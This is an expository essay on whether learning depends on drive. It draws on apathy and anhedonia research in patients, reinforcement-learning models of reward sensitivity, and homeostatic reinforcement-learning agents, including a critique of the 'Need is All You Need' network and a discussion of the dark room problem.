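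Even if the teaching view is entirely right, it would not revive Hull's theory, because a prediction error is a correction and need not involve a bodily need. In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) found that brief bursts of dopamine also drive learning about the relation between neutral events, neither of which is a reward. Later studies in rats and humans also suggest that the signal carries more than information about value. On this evidence, an animal brain may need some kind of training signal, but the signal can work even when the events being learned about meet none of the animal's needs.

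### What the animals still had

None of these animals was completely indifferent while learning. The rats were awake, moving about and, in most cases, hungry. The dopamine-deficient mice ate food in the maze, and Robinson and colleagues concluded that they liked it. The experiment removed dopamine-dependent wanting, but the mice were still learning about a reward that gave them pleasure and nourishment.

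Caffeine may also have supplied some of the motivation that the mice lost to the mutation. *Caffeine Modulates Food Intake Depending on the Context* describes a test in which eight ordinary mice received a dopamine-depleting drug and then chose between the arms of a T-maze. The drug made them less willing to work for the more attractive food. With 5 milligrams of caffeine per kilogram of body weight, they chose the arm that required more effort more often, though not as often as before the drug. Half that dose did not have this effect. Caffeine therefore affects more than movement, so we can't conclude that Robinson and colleagues' mice had no motivation during training, even though they had no dopamine.

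The results show more clearly what animals stop doing when motivation is weak. Rats that were never fed in the maze kept walking but made little effort to avoid blind alleys. Without dopamine or a stimulant, the mutant mice hardly moved or ate. In both cases behavior was impaired, and any effect on learning could have followed from that, since an animal that stays in one corner of a maze gets no information about the rest.

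Human infants need to move less because adults bring things to them. In 2005 Campanella and Rovee-Collier reported showing three-month-olds two hand puppets together, at an age when babies can't yet imitate. Three months later the babies saw an adult perform an action with one puppet, and they copied it with the other far more often than babies who had never seen the two together. They had learned to associate the puppets by looking, without a reward. They were presumably interested in the puppets, and a baby who hadn't looked would have learned nothing, but the adults chose what the babies could see.

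A maze also gives an animal little to learn. Tolman and Honzik's rats had fourteen junctions to master, and 22 days in the maze could not show whether an animal with no need to satisfy would keep looking for new problems. Harlow's monkeys came closer to showing this because they worked at a puzzle without a reward, but Harlow had built the puzzle and put it in front of them.

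## People who lose their drive: apathy after depression and brain injury

Unlike a rat, a person who has stopped doing things can try to explain why. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* (Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues, 2018) includes a doctor's interview with a woman who has disease in the small blood vessels of her brain. She used to sew her daughter's clothes, knit, read and shop, and now she mostly watches television. She tells the doctor that nothing stops her from reading except that she can't be bothered. When he asks whether she would like to sew again, she says part of her wants to say yes. Yet she describes her mood as good, laughs about annoying her husband, and enjoys the cinema when her daughter takes her.

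The woman has *apathy*, a clinical loss of self-initiated, goal-directed behaviour, thought or feeling. Her good mood sets her apart from people with depression. She doesn't seem to have *anhedonia*, a loss of pleasure, either. Someone with anhedonia might go to the cinema out of habit and get nothing from the film, whereas she enjoys the film but rarely sets out to do things she enjoys. In Berridge's terms, she still likes things but has mostly stopped wanting them.

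Le Heron and colleagues report apathy in 38% of people with depression, about 50% of people with Alzheimer's disease and about 30% of people after a stroke, though they warn that estimates vary widely with how researchers measure it. Apathy also exists in milder forms. In *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy*, Bonnelle, Veromann and colleagues (2015) gave questionnaires to healthy adults and found that apathy was separable from both depression and anhedonia. The separation was clearest for questions about getting things started, while questions about intellectual curiosity and emotional response partly overlapped with anhedonia.

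Adults with apathy are probably the closest example we have of intelligent learners who have lost their drive but kept most of their other abilities. If learning depends directly on drive, they should learn badly even when someone gives them the material. If drive matters mainly for acting, they should learn normally but do little with what they know.

### A man who stopped guessing

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man. Strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. This is an output region of the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that help to select and start actions. KD recovered physically within days, but he went from exuberant to reserved and remarked that his friends found him boring. He lost his job and then did not get round to claiming unemployment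 benefit. He had been keen on music, but after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. His intelligence was normal, and he scored outside the depressed range on three standard scales.

The researchers tested him with two games that he played by moving his eyes. In the traffic-light game, he watched a red light turn amber and then green, and had to look at a target as soon as possible after green. A look that began *t* milliseconds after green earned this many pence:

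150 × e^(−*t*/100)

People need about 200 milliseconds to react to a light, and by then the reward had shrunk to about 20 pence. A player who guessed when green would come, and started to move 50 milliseconds after it appeared, earned about 91 pence. A guess that came too soon cost 10 pence. The amber light lasted three quarters of a second on average but varied from trial to trial, so nobody could time their guess perfectly, though guessing was usually worth the risk.

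On 42% of trials, healthy men of about KD's age moved too early to be reacting to the green light, and about half of these guesses succeeded. KD guessed on 8% of trials. The healthy men guessed more as they went on, from 30.5% of their first hundred trials to 44.6% of their third hundred, while KD began at 8% and ended at 7%. KD earned 14 pence a trial, and the healthy men earned 18.

The other game had no fines, so a dislike of risking one can't explain KD's results in it. A target appeared on the left or the right, and he had to look at it as fast as he could. Only one side paid, with more money for faster looks, and after 10 to 14 trials the paying side switched without warning. Healthy volunteers took 206 milliseconds to look at the paying side and 219 to look at the other. KD took 235 and 236, so the money made almost no difference to his speed.

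He then took a single dose of L-dopa, the drug that restored dopamine in the mutant mice. An hour later he guessed on 14% of his first hundred trials in the traffic-light game and 43% of his last hundred. In the left-right game he was now 27 milliseconds faster towards the paying side. Practice explains little of this, because six healthy men who played again after an hour without the drug barely changed. The same dose had no significant effect on the speed or earnings of twelve other healthy volunteers in the traffic-light game.

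KD's apathy improved moderately over several months on L-dopa. His doctors then withdrew it. After four weeks without medication, he no longer favoured the paying side and guessed at roughly his original rate. Later he took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. On this drug he guessed on 45% of trials and earned 27 pence a trial, as much as the best of the healthy volunteers. He also talked more freely, took an interest in events around him and found a job.

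KD's eye movements alone do not show whether he had failed to learn that guessing paid or had learned it but not bothered to guess. If he had learned it in the first session without showing it, as Tolman and Honzik's rats learned their maze, his guessing should have jumped as soon as the drug took effect. Instead it rose over several hundred trials, as if he were learning the game for the first time. But KD stopped guessing when the drug was stopped, and someone who has learned that guessing pays should still know it a month later. Adam and colleagues conclude that the drug probably did more than affect learning, and that dopamine may also have made him more willing to make an effort. Both explanations are probably partly right. Asking him which strategy paid best might have helped to distinguish them.

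KD is one patient, and Adam and colleagues don't describe any session in which he took a placebo. A scan also suggested that his main dopamine pathway was intact, so the drugs may have compensated for damage elsewhere. His recovery therefore doesn't show that a lack of dopamine caused his apathy.

### People who act when someone asks them

Some patients are much less active than KD. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) summarises the French neurologist Laplane's description of a syndrome he called loss of psychic self-activation. Patients show almost no initiative, move and speak little of their own accord, and report feeling mentally empty. They lose interest in what used to occupy them, and even thinking no longer starts by itself. Yet the inactivity may disappear when someone else stimulates them.

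In their influential classification of apathy, Levy and Dubois call this an *auto-activation deficit*. Patients with it have trouble starting thoughts and actions but can respond relatively well to outside direction. Levy and Dubois regard it as the most severe form of apathy and suggest that damage to the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides may cause it. KD's strokes affected the same region. In akinetic mutism, which is even more disabling, patients are awake and able to sense and move but hardly speak or act.

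The prompted patients show that a person can keep an ability but never use it unprompted, much like computer systems that work only on request. A prompt not only gets a person to act but also settles which of many possible things to do, so patients who have lost self-activation may lack the ability to choose as much as the energy to carry out a choice. Palmisano and colleagues add that after a brain injury many people need further cues to finish a task they have begun.

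Other patients seem able to choose goals but have lost the energy to pursue them. Clinicians use the term *adynamia* for people who often know what they want and talk about their plans but don't begin. A person can therefore have a goal without being moved to act on it.

A patient who makes coffee when asked is using a skill learned before the injury, which doesn't show that learning is intact. To find out whether people with weak motivation learn more slowly, researchers have to give them something new to learn. Palmisano and colleagues report that adynamia also interferes with learning new ways of coping during rehabilitation.

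### Slow learning or weak reward

A person who responds little to reward may be learning slowly or may be getting less out of each reward. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, separate these possibilities by adding one number to the prediction-error rule. The new number, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is reward sensitivity, or how much a reward *r* is worth to the person who gets it:

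δ = ρ*r* − *V*

The expectation *V* still moves by a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate α. Suppose that a reward of 1 arrives every time. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.2, the expectation approaches 1, as before. Halving α to 0.1 slows the climb, but the expectation still ends near 1. If reward sensitivity ρ falls to 0.3 and α stays at 0.2, the expectation goes to 0.06, then 0.108, and levels off near 0.3. Someone with low reward sensitivity therefore learns just as quickly but arrives at a lower value.

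The two cases look much alike early on, so researchers need a lot of data to distinguish them. Huys and colleagues combined six sets of experiments, with 392 sessions from 313 people. In each trial, a participant briefly saw a cartoon face and reported whether its mouth was long or short, a difference that was hard to see. Participants weren't told that correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one kind of mouth and only 30% for the other. When they are unsure, people who are sensitive to reward gradually start to favour the answer that pays more often.

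Participants who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (ρ), but anhedonia was not related to learning rate (α). Comparisons between people with and without major depression also favoured a difference in reward sensitivity over one in learning rate. This supports the idea that someone can learn at a normal speed and still respond less to rewards. But when the model is fitted to behaviour, a change in one parameter can partly offset a change in the other. The group comparisons also tested only which parameter better explained a difference. When Huys and colleagues tested whether the groups differed in either parameter, they found no strong evidence that they did.

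Later results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression* (2021) reports nearly the reverse pattern. Depressed participants with greater anhedonia had a slower reward learning rate and higher sensitivity to outcomes, but this relation disappeared when the analysis also included people without depression. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) screened 1,000 people online and compared 111 with high anhedonia to 95 with low anhedonia. Participants chose repeatedly among three options whose chances of winning or losing a token drifted over time. The researchers had predicted lower reward sensitivity in the high-anhedonia group, but they found no reliable difference in sensitivity or learning rate, for rewards or punishments. The data favoured "no difference" by between about 3 to 1 and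 6 to 1. The paper also cites a recent meta-analysis, which found that differences between people with and without depression were modest and depended heavily on the task.

The evidence that depression and anhedonia reduce the value of reward but not the speed of learning is suggestive at best. It also concerns anhedonia rather than apathy, so someone like the woman who enjoys the cinema might score normally on every measure in these studies.

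### After the low mood has gone

A person can recover from a depressive episode, sleep and eat normally, stop feeling sad, and still not go back to the things they used to do. Such a case would be especially informative because low mood could no longer explain the inactivity. Huys and colleagues used six data sets, one of which compared currently healthy people with and without a history of depression, 85 in all. It gave only weak evidence of lower reward sensitivity in those who had been depressed. But participants were chosen for past depression and present health, not for lasting apathy, so the average could easily have failed to reflect a small apathetic minority.

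Medication may also leave people indifferent. Many patients who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), common antidepressants that act on the chemical signal serotonin, report emotional blunting, in which good and bad events alike affect them less. In patients, it is hard to tell the drug's effect from lingering symptoms of the illness. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, avoided this difficulty by recruiting healthy people who had never needed the drug. For an average of 26 days, 32 of them took the SSRI escitalopram and 34 took a placebo.

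In one test, the volunteers had to learn by trial and error which of the options was usually rewarded, and adjust when the better option became the worse one. The escitalopram group showed lower reinforcement sensitivity, meaning that past rewards and punishments influenced their choices less. Their learning rates for reward and punishment did not differ from the placebo group's. On a separate decision task, the escitalopram group was also less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. The researchers found no reliable change in memory, attention or the other abilities they tested.

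This is close to the pattern in which drive matters for acting but not for learning, though the volunteers had not become apathetic. A low sensitivity score could also mean that a person chose somewhat at random, even if rewards felt as good as ever. The estimate in the trial-and-error test relied on a 90% interval, which is more lenient than the usual 95%, but the decision task showed an effect in the same direction.

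Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 64 volunteers from the same trial while they learned to win money and avoid losing it (*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*). In this test, three weeks of escitalopram did reduce learning from punishment. It also reduced activity during reward trials in the intraparietal sulcus, a region the researchers link to representing the value of an outcome. The length of treatment may matter too. *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* found that a single dose impaired learning when rewards were uncertain. The drug seems to make outcomes matter less to people, which in some tasks makes them learn less from those outcomes.

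### When researchers measure apathy itself

Schizophrenia often includes apathy, so researchers can compare patients who have the same diagnosis but different amounts of drive. Hartmann-Riemer, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2017), in *Deficits in reinforcement learning but no link to apathy*, showed pairs of drawings to 64 patients and 19 healthy people, who had to learn which drawing in each pair to choose. In some pairs the right drawing usually won a ten-cent coin, and in others it usually avoided losing one. The patients learned less well than the healthy group, but the more apathetic half of the patients learned about as well as the less apathetic half.

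An earlier study by Gold and colleagues, with a very similar task, found the opposite. Their highly apathetic patients were poor at learning to win money but normal at learning to avoid losing it. In a later phase without feedback, these patients also did not prefer drawings that had won money to drawings that had only prevented a loss. If this is right, apathy does go with a learning deficit, but only in learning from gains.

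Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues made their version easier after five patients in a pilot all failed to learn the original. They also excluded seven patients who did no better than chance. Both decisions were reasonable, but they could have removed the people in whom apathy and poor learning go together. The general deficit is also uncertain, because the difference between patients and healthy people disappeared once the analysis controlled for overall cognitive ability.

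Evidence from Parkinson's disease gives some support to Gold. Le Heron and colleagues describe a study in which apathetic patients playing a gambling game had a weaker electrical brain response to the outcome than patients without apathy. Neuroscientists think such responses help people learn which actions are worth repeating. We would expect a weaker response if apathy affected learning itself, though the response alone doesn't show that the patients failed to learn.

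One reason for the disagreement may be that apathy has several causes. Le Heron, Apps and Husain (2018), in *The anatomy of apathy*, propose that a motivated person has to be willing to make an effort, keep it up and learn which efforts bring rewards, and that a failure of any of these could make someone apathetic. Some apathetic patients might then learn badly and others well, in proportions that vary between studies.

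### Two people who learn equally fast

Suppose Ana and Ben have both had strokes, and a therapist drives each of them to the same swimming class ten times. Ana feels the reward of the class as 1.0, and Ben feels it as 0.3. Both start out expecting a reward of zero and learn at a rate of 0.2. After ten classes, Ana expects a reward of 0.89 and Ben expects 0.27. Each now expects 89% of the reward they actually feel, so they have learned equally well.

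The therapist then stops driving them. Getting to the pool alone takes effort, which lowers the value of going by 0.5 for each of them. Going still has a net value of 0.39 for Ana, rising to 0.5 once her expectation has settled at 1.0, so she goes. For Ben the net value is −0.23, and it would still be −0.2 if he knew the class perfectly, so he stays at home. A researcher who recorded only attendance would wrongly conclude that Ben had learned nothing about swimming.

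More lessons wouldn't get Ben out of the house, because his expectation can't rise above 0.3. A class more than twice as rewarding would, since he would feel a reward of 2 as 0.6. An easier journey would also work, and prompts or practical help may work for patients partly by reducing the effort needed.

Some patients do behave like Ben. Le Heron and colleagues describe experiments in which people with Parkinson's disease or CADASIL, an inherited disease of the small blood vessels in the brain, decided whether to exert physical effort for rewards of different sizes. Patients with apathy turned down more offers than those without it because small rewards tempted them less, not because hard work put them off more. They would work hard if the reward was high enough. Their pupils also widened less at the prospect of a reward.

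In other people, the cost of effort may matter more. Bonnelle and colleagues had 50 healthy volunteers squeeze a handgrip for money. The more apathetic ones squeezed less hard overall, but they increased their force by a larger percentage when the stake rose from ten pence to a pound, so they did respond to reward. The researchers conclude that apathy in healthy people goes with a higher subjective cost of effort when rewards are small. Ben would also stay at home if he enjoyed the class as much as Ana but felt the journey as a cost of 1.2.

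Bonnelle and colleagues also mention patients with apathy after damage to the basal ganglia. Their skin conductance responded more strongly to large sums of money than to small ones, but they adjusted their grip less than healthy people do. The reward seems to have registered normally, and the problem arose between valuing it and acting on it.

### What a learner misses by staying at home

Ben's learning rate is as good as Ana's, but it applies only to things that happen to him. After *n* experiences, either of them has covered this fraction of the distance to the right expectation:

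1 − (1 − α)^*n*

With α at 0.2, ten experiences give 0.89, one gives 0.2 and none gives zero. Hull's formula for habit strength had a similar shape, but his *N* counted occasions when a reward followed a response, while *n* here counts experiences of any kind. Drive helps determine *n*, so it can have a large effect on what a person learns even if it doesn't appear in the learning rule.

The loss grows over time. If a new teacher made the class three times as good, Ben would feel it as 0.9, easily enough to justify the journey. But his expectation stays at 0.27, which keeps him away, so he doesn't find out that the class has improved. Ana finds out at her next visit. She may also hear about a choir at the pool, join it and discover that she can't read music. Much of open-ended learning depends on one activity leading to another in this way, and Ben misses the later steps as well as the first.

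KD faced a small version of this trap in the traffic-light game. Only 2.2% of his looks in the first session were successful guesses, about 11 in 500 trials, while a typical healthy volunteer had about 105. He therefore had far fewer chances to notice how well guessing paid. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the left-right game he had to look at the target on every trial, whichever side it was on. He collected evidence about both sides, just as everyone else did, and still showed no preference for the paying one.

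If the problem is too little experience, other people can provide some. Palmisano and colleagues note that reminders can get patients with brain injuries to start activities, but they also found that treatments aimed specifically at initiation and motivation are rare and have often not been tested in well-designed trials. Patients who are prompted have new experiences and can learn from them, but whoever prompts them decides what they learn about.

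There is little direct evidence on whether apathetic people explore less when exploring takes almost no effort. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* (2026) comes closest, but it measured anhedonia rather than apathy. People with more anhedonia didn't switch between options significantly less often overall, but they began with a lower expectation that the environment would change, which would give them less reason to recheck options that had disappointed them. An animal looking for food has to compare its present patch with what it could find elsewhere. Le Heron and colleagues raise, as a question for future study, whether apathetic people underrate the alternatives to what they are doing, so that even sitting on the couch may never seem worth interrupting.

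### How far the comparison with machines goes

KD had already learned to speak, work and get on with people before his strokes. Hunger, curiosity and the wish for company had shaped his brain for four decades, and evolution had shaped its wiring before that. His case shows what happens when a learner with this history loses its drive, but not whether a learner that never had any drive would fail to develop the abilities KD kept or would acquire them another way.

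We also can't infer that learning needs motivation when a brain injury impairs both, because the two may simply depend on the same brain tissue. The regions that Le Heron and colleagues most often connect with apathy, the anterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, help both to set the value of an action and to learn from its outcome. An engineer can separate these functions, for instance by using one program to collect experience and another to learn from it.

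Inactivity also limits learning in machines, but only in those that must gather their own experience. A robot that values a reward at 0.3 and the effort of moving at 0.5 will stay where it is and learn as little as Ben. A program that receives its data from someone else is more like Ben while the therapist was still driving him. Neither case requires the machine's survival to be at stake, since Ben stays at home based only on reward and effort.

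Apathy also affects much more than a survival drive. KD stopped caring about music, conversation and work, none of which he needed to stay alive, but he still waited for his dinner. Akinetic mutism abolishes even primary needs, according to Palmisano and colleagues, but it also abolishes all other motivation. An advocate of the survival argument would need a patient who lost only the concern for survival, and no patient described here did.

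The same patients are a problem for the version of that argument that starts from precariousness. After his strokes, KD's body still maintained itself and he would still have died without food, so he had as much at stake as before. Yet he no longer set himself projects. A stake in one's own survival is therefore not enough for self-directed agency, even if it turns out to be necessary.

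## Artificial agents given needs of their own

KD's strokes took away motives he had. Researchers can do the opposite with machines by giving a need to a learning program that has none and seeing what changes.

The usual method is to give a reinforcement learner a simulated body, with variables such as energy or water that its actions raise or lower. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin wanted to derive the reward from the state of the body rather than from a designer's rule. Behaviourists had held that animals seek rewards, and defined a reward as whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin tried to avoid this circular reasoning by starting from the stability of the body, which researchers can observe.

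### Reward as a fall in drive

Their theory, *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, uses four quantities. The *internal state* is the current value of each variable that the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. The *set point* is the ideal value of each variable. The *drive* is the distance between the internal state and the set point, and the *reward* for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. Hull had also tied reward to drive reduction, but in this theory a program can calculate the reward at every step.

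Write *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on for the current values, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the set points. The drive *D* and the reward *r* are then:

*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|^*n* + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|^*n* + …)^(1/*m*)

*r* = *D* before the outcome − *D* after it

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set point, and how different needs affect one another. In the simplest useful case, energy is the body's only variable, *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, so the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. Suppose an agent is 40 units short of its set point and eats three meals of 20 units each.

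| | Position | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before eating | 40 units short | 1600 | |
| After the first meal | 20 units short | 400 | 1200 |
| After the second meal | at the set point | 0 | 400 |
| After the third meal | 20 units over | 400 | −400 |

The meals are identical, but the first is worth three times as much as the second, and eating the third incurs a penalty. The drive is *satiable*, meaning that the agent can satisfy it completely and then gain nothing more from it. By contrast, a program that earned 20 points for every meal would keep eating as long as there was food.

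Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with *n* greater than *m* and both greater than 1, because needs then compete. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a 2-unit meal is worth 4 to an agent that is 2 units short of food and not thirsty, but only about 0.5 if the agent is also 4 units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to people not playing chess on an empty stomach. In this model, a pressing need makes an agent less responsive to everything unrelated to that need, much as thirst seems to have kept Spence and Lippitt's rats from learning to use the food they ran past. This gives some reason to doubt that a threat to survival would produce broad learning.

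The main mathematical result is that an agent that maximizes its reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, but only if it discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the hungry agent lets its shortfall grow from 40 units to 60 before it eats three meals. Without discounting, the squared drive gives it rewards of −2000, 2000, 1200 and 400, for a total of 1600. It would earn the same total by eating two meals straight away, so it has no reason to avoid starving first. If each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by 10%, eating immediately is worth 1560 and starving first only about 1064.

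### What the agents learned

Keramati and Gutkin tested the theory against an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working and a yellow key began to deliver water, into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Animals in the first group soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked it less and less. The second group never switched, even though the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

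The simulated agents behaved in the same way, pecking more as they learned what the yellow key did and less as they approached the set point. The stomach group failed to learn because Keramati and Gutkin assumed that the brain estimates a drink's benefit from its taste and feel, and water that goes straight to the stomach provides neither. So even in a theory built on bodily needs, an agent learns nothing from meeting a need unless it also receives a signal that connects the action with the benefit.

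Agents with needs can learn to act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers an animal's temperature, but if a cue comes before each injection, the animal gradually learns to counteract the fall. Keramati and Gutkin let an agent choose to start warming itself when it received the cue. It learned to do this because it kept its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours. Baldassarre contrasts bodily motives with curiosity, and *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* observes that, on a strict reading of his account, a bodily need can motivate an animal only after the need has arisen, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's agent acted on a need that it had only predicted.

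A need also limits where an agent gathers experience. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at each step, at first at random. Each step away from the set point brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to take that step again. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. This is a good way for an animal to learn, since it can't find out which body temperatures are fatal by trying them, but it also meant the agent learned nothing about states farther away.

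Later agents had more complicated bodies. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews agents that learned from camera images, agents that controlled many joints, and a physical robot. In simulations that Yoshida and others published in 2024, the reward depended only on the agent's internal state, but the agents still learned to move their whole bodies because they couldn't get food without moving.

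These results give some support to Man and Damasio's hope that an engineer could make a machine vulnerable and let it learn the rest itself, since nobody had rewarded the agents for moving well. But reinforcement learners without bodily needs also discover unplanned behaviour. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) mentions strategies that emerged when simulated wrestlers competed.

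*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) summarises work by Yoshida that comes closest to directly comparing learners with and without a need. A simple reward for capturing food did not lead an agent to regulate its internal state. This fits the example of the three meals, because an agent that earns the same reward for each meal has no reason to stop at the set point. The internal need therefore improved regulation, but the comparison does not show that an agent with a need learns more things or keeps learning for longer.

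Having several needs may also improve learning. Yoshida and colleagues describe work by Dulberg and others in which separate parts of an agent each learned to satisfy one need and competed to choose the next action. This seemed to make the agent more efficient in complex environments. The advantage came from dividing the learning problem into parts, so an agent with several ordinary tasks might benefit too.

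In nearly all these studies, the agent regulates a variable such as energy, and its reward does not include its own survival. Another of Yoshida's studies comes closer to a survival drive. According to *CTCS-HRRL*, that study treats homeostasis as a survival problem and has the agent maximise its probability of surviving over many steps.

### Three needs that cannot replace one another

Adding needs together can hide a fatal shortage. Suppose an agent dies if it is 10 units short of either oxygen or cooling, and its drive is the sum of the squared shortages. An agent that is 8 units short of both has a drive of 64 + 64, or 128. An agent that is 11 units short of oxygen alone has a drive of 121, so by this measure the dead agent is better off than the living one. Fourth powers would correct this case but still would not set a limit that the agent must never cross.

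In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) make this objection using the example of an animal in a burning building. If the animal treated overheating and suffocation as parts of one total need, it might move away from the flames and ignore the lack of oxygen. Their agent has three competing needs, which its model of itself keeps separate.

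At each step, the agent receives only limited information about its simulated body and surroundings, from which it must infer how well each need is being met. It gives priority to one need after considering how urgent the others are and what opportunities are nearby. It then chooses a course of action to meet that need, and becomes more or less confident in the choice as results come in. To choose between courses of action, it ultimately compares them by a single number, calculated from a model in which plenty of one resource cannot make up for a lack of another.

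Solms and colleagues argue that a chatbot's mistakes don't threaten its survival, whereas their agent moves closer to "its own oblivion" when it misjudges its needs. They also argue that such an agent could have feelings, though nobody could observe them directly.

Solms and colleagues predict that if a place gives off signals that used to mean a need was about to be met, the agent will keep going back there even when the place no longer offers anything useful. Animals return in a similar way to places where they have received cocaine. The agent should give up only when the neglected need has grown large enough to outweigh the misleading signals. This behaviour would be easy to observe, but Solms and colleagues do not report a test. If the prediction is right, an agent can learn something false from its needs, because it learns from signs of satisfaction and cannot check its body directly.

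It is less clear what the threat of ceasing to exist adds to learning. Solms and colleagues put the word "survival" in quotation marks and say that their agent is in many ways not so different from one that learns a computer game. A game-playing program can also lose everything by making a mistake. To find out whether the threat matters, researchers would have to compare the agent with a second one that has the same three variables, information and method of choosing, but continues after a failure. Even then, the two might learn different things only because the agent that died had less time to learn.

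### A network that controls its own learning rate

In all the agents above, a need affects what the agent does. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) goes further and makes a network's ability to learn depend on what it perceives. Man and colleagues criticise earlier systems for regulating arbitrary values that designers had merely labelled homeostatic. They wanted a network whose own working parts were exposed to the consequences of its decisions.

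The network's task is to recognise handwritten digits. A low learning rate suits a stable world, because the network can make small corrections without disturbing what it already knows. In a rapidly changing world, a low rate leaves the network attached to rules that no longer apply. The network starts with a rate of 0.005 and can change it by a tenth of that amount at a time. It does this as follows:

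1. It looks at an image and guesses which digit it shows.
2. If the guess is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, "ingesting" the digit would raise the learning rate. If the guess is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, it would lower the rate.
3. The network runs two simulations of itself on recently seen images and their labels, for example the last hundred. One simulated copy learns at the changed rate and the other at the current rate.
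4. If the copy with the changed rate classifies those images more accurately, the network accepts the change. Otherwise it rejects the digit and keeps its current rate.
5. It then learns from the current image at the rate it has chosen.

The network considers such a change only at intervals, for instance after every hundred images, but learns from every image.

To make the world change, Man and colleagues swapped the labels of two digits chosen at random. After one swap, the correct answer for every picture of a zero was "nine", and for every nine it was "zero". The swap also reversed the effects of those pictures on the learning rate. Man and colleagues varied how often they swapped labels and compared the needy network with two others, one with a constant learning rate and one whose rate changed at random.

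With no swaps, the network with the constant rate was the most accurate. The needy network was only slightly worse and remained close up to about 10 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every hundred images, the constant network did little better than chance, while the needy network continued to improve. The network with a random rate gave very uneven results. Man and colleagues found the same general pattern with small pictures of clothing.

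They attribute the advantage to the network having its own "skin in the game". The experiment doesn't establish this. Only the needy network encountered objects that could affect its ability to learn, but it was also the only one with a way of finding a better learning rate, which could explain the result by itself. When the labels change every hundred images, a copy with a higher rate will often do better on recent images, so repeated comparisons will push the rate up. Neither control network made such comparisons.

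The pseudocode (a plain outline of the program) makes the role of vulnerability even more doubtful. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, it considers raising its learning rate and does so if the simulation favours a higher rate, although a real 3 is supposed to lower it. The true digit has no effect on the rate at this point. A wrong guess therefore leads the network to consider a different change than a correct guess would, but it cannot cause a hidden harmful change. The network also tests every change on a copy before accepting it, which removes much of the danger.

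Researchers could test whether vulnerability helped by keeping the comparison between copies but proposing each rise or fall in the learning rate at random, so that the digits had no effect on the network. If this version did equally well at 500 swaps, vulnerability would have contributed nothing. They should also try a higher constant rate, since a fixed rate of 0.005 may have been too low for such a fast-changing world.

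Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of a network's changes during training. They argue that such methods accumulate information from earlier examples, which becomes misleading when the rules change. Even if so, a comparison would have shown whether the needy network was better than what engineers already use. The needy network also takes extra computation, because it trains two copies each time it evaluates a change.

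Another experiment alternated between periods of slow and fast change. The network with needs raised its learning rate quickly when change sped up but mostly failed to lower it when change slowed, which may explain its poorer accuracy in later slow periods. The network is only loosely "homeostatic", because its learning rate has no set point to return to.

The network kept learning as long as the labels kept changing, but it did not look for new problems, and it relied on Man and colleagues to supply the correct label for every image. The constant network received the same images and labels but could not keep up with the changes. The experiment is therefore evidence that a changing world requires a flexible learner, but it provides little evidence that the learner must have something to lose.

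### Why a satisfied agent may stop learning

Designers of motives often find that an agent can satisfy the motive in some trivial way. Guttenberg and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to avoid surprise. It could build an excellent model of the world to predict what will happen, but switching off its senses would be easier. This is called the *dark room problem*, because an agent that wants only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there.

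Critics have often raised this objection against the free-energy principle, the theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that living things act to keep surprise low. A review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have some purpose besides reducing surprise.

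Defenders answer that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that animals have built-in expectations, such as not becoming dehydrated. A person in an empty dark room would soon be thirsty. Thirst is highly surprising in this technical sense, so the theory predicts that the person will leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might reasonably stay much longer.

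Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that optimism about the dark could just as well lead an agent to enter the room.

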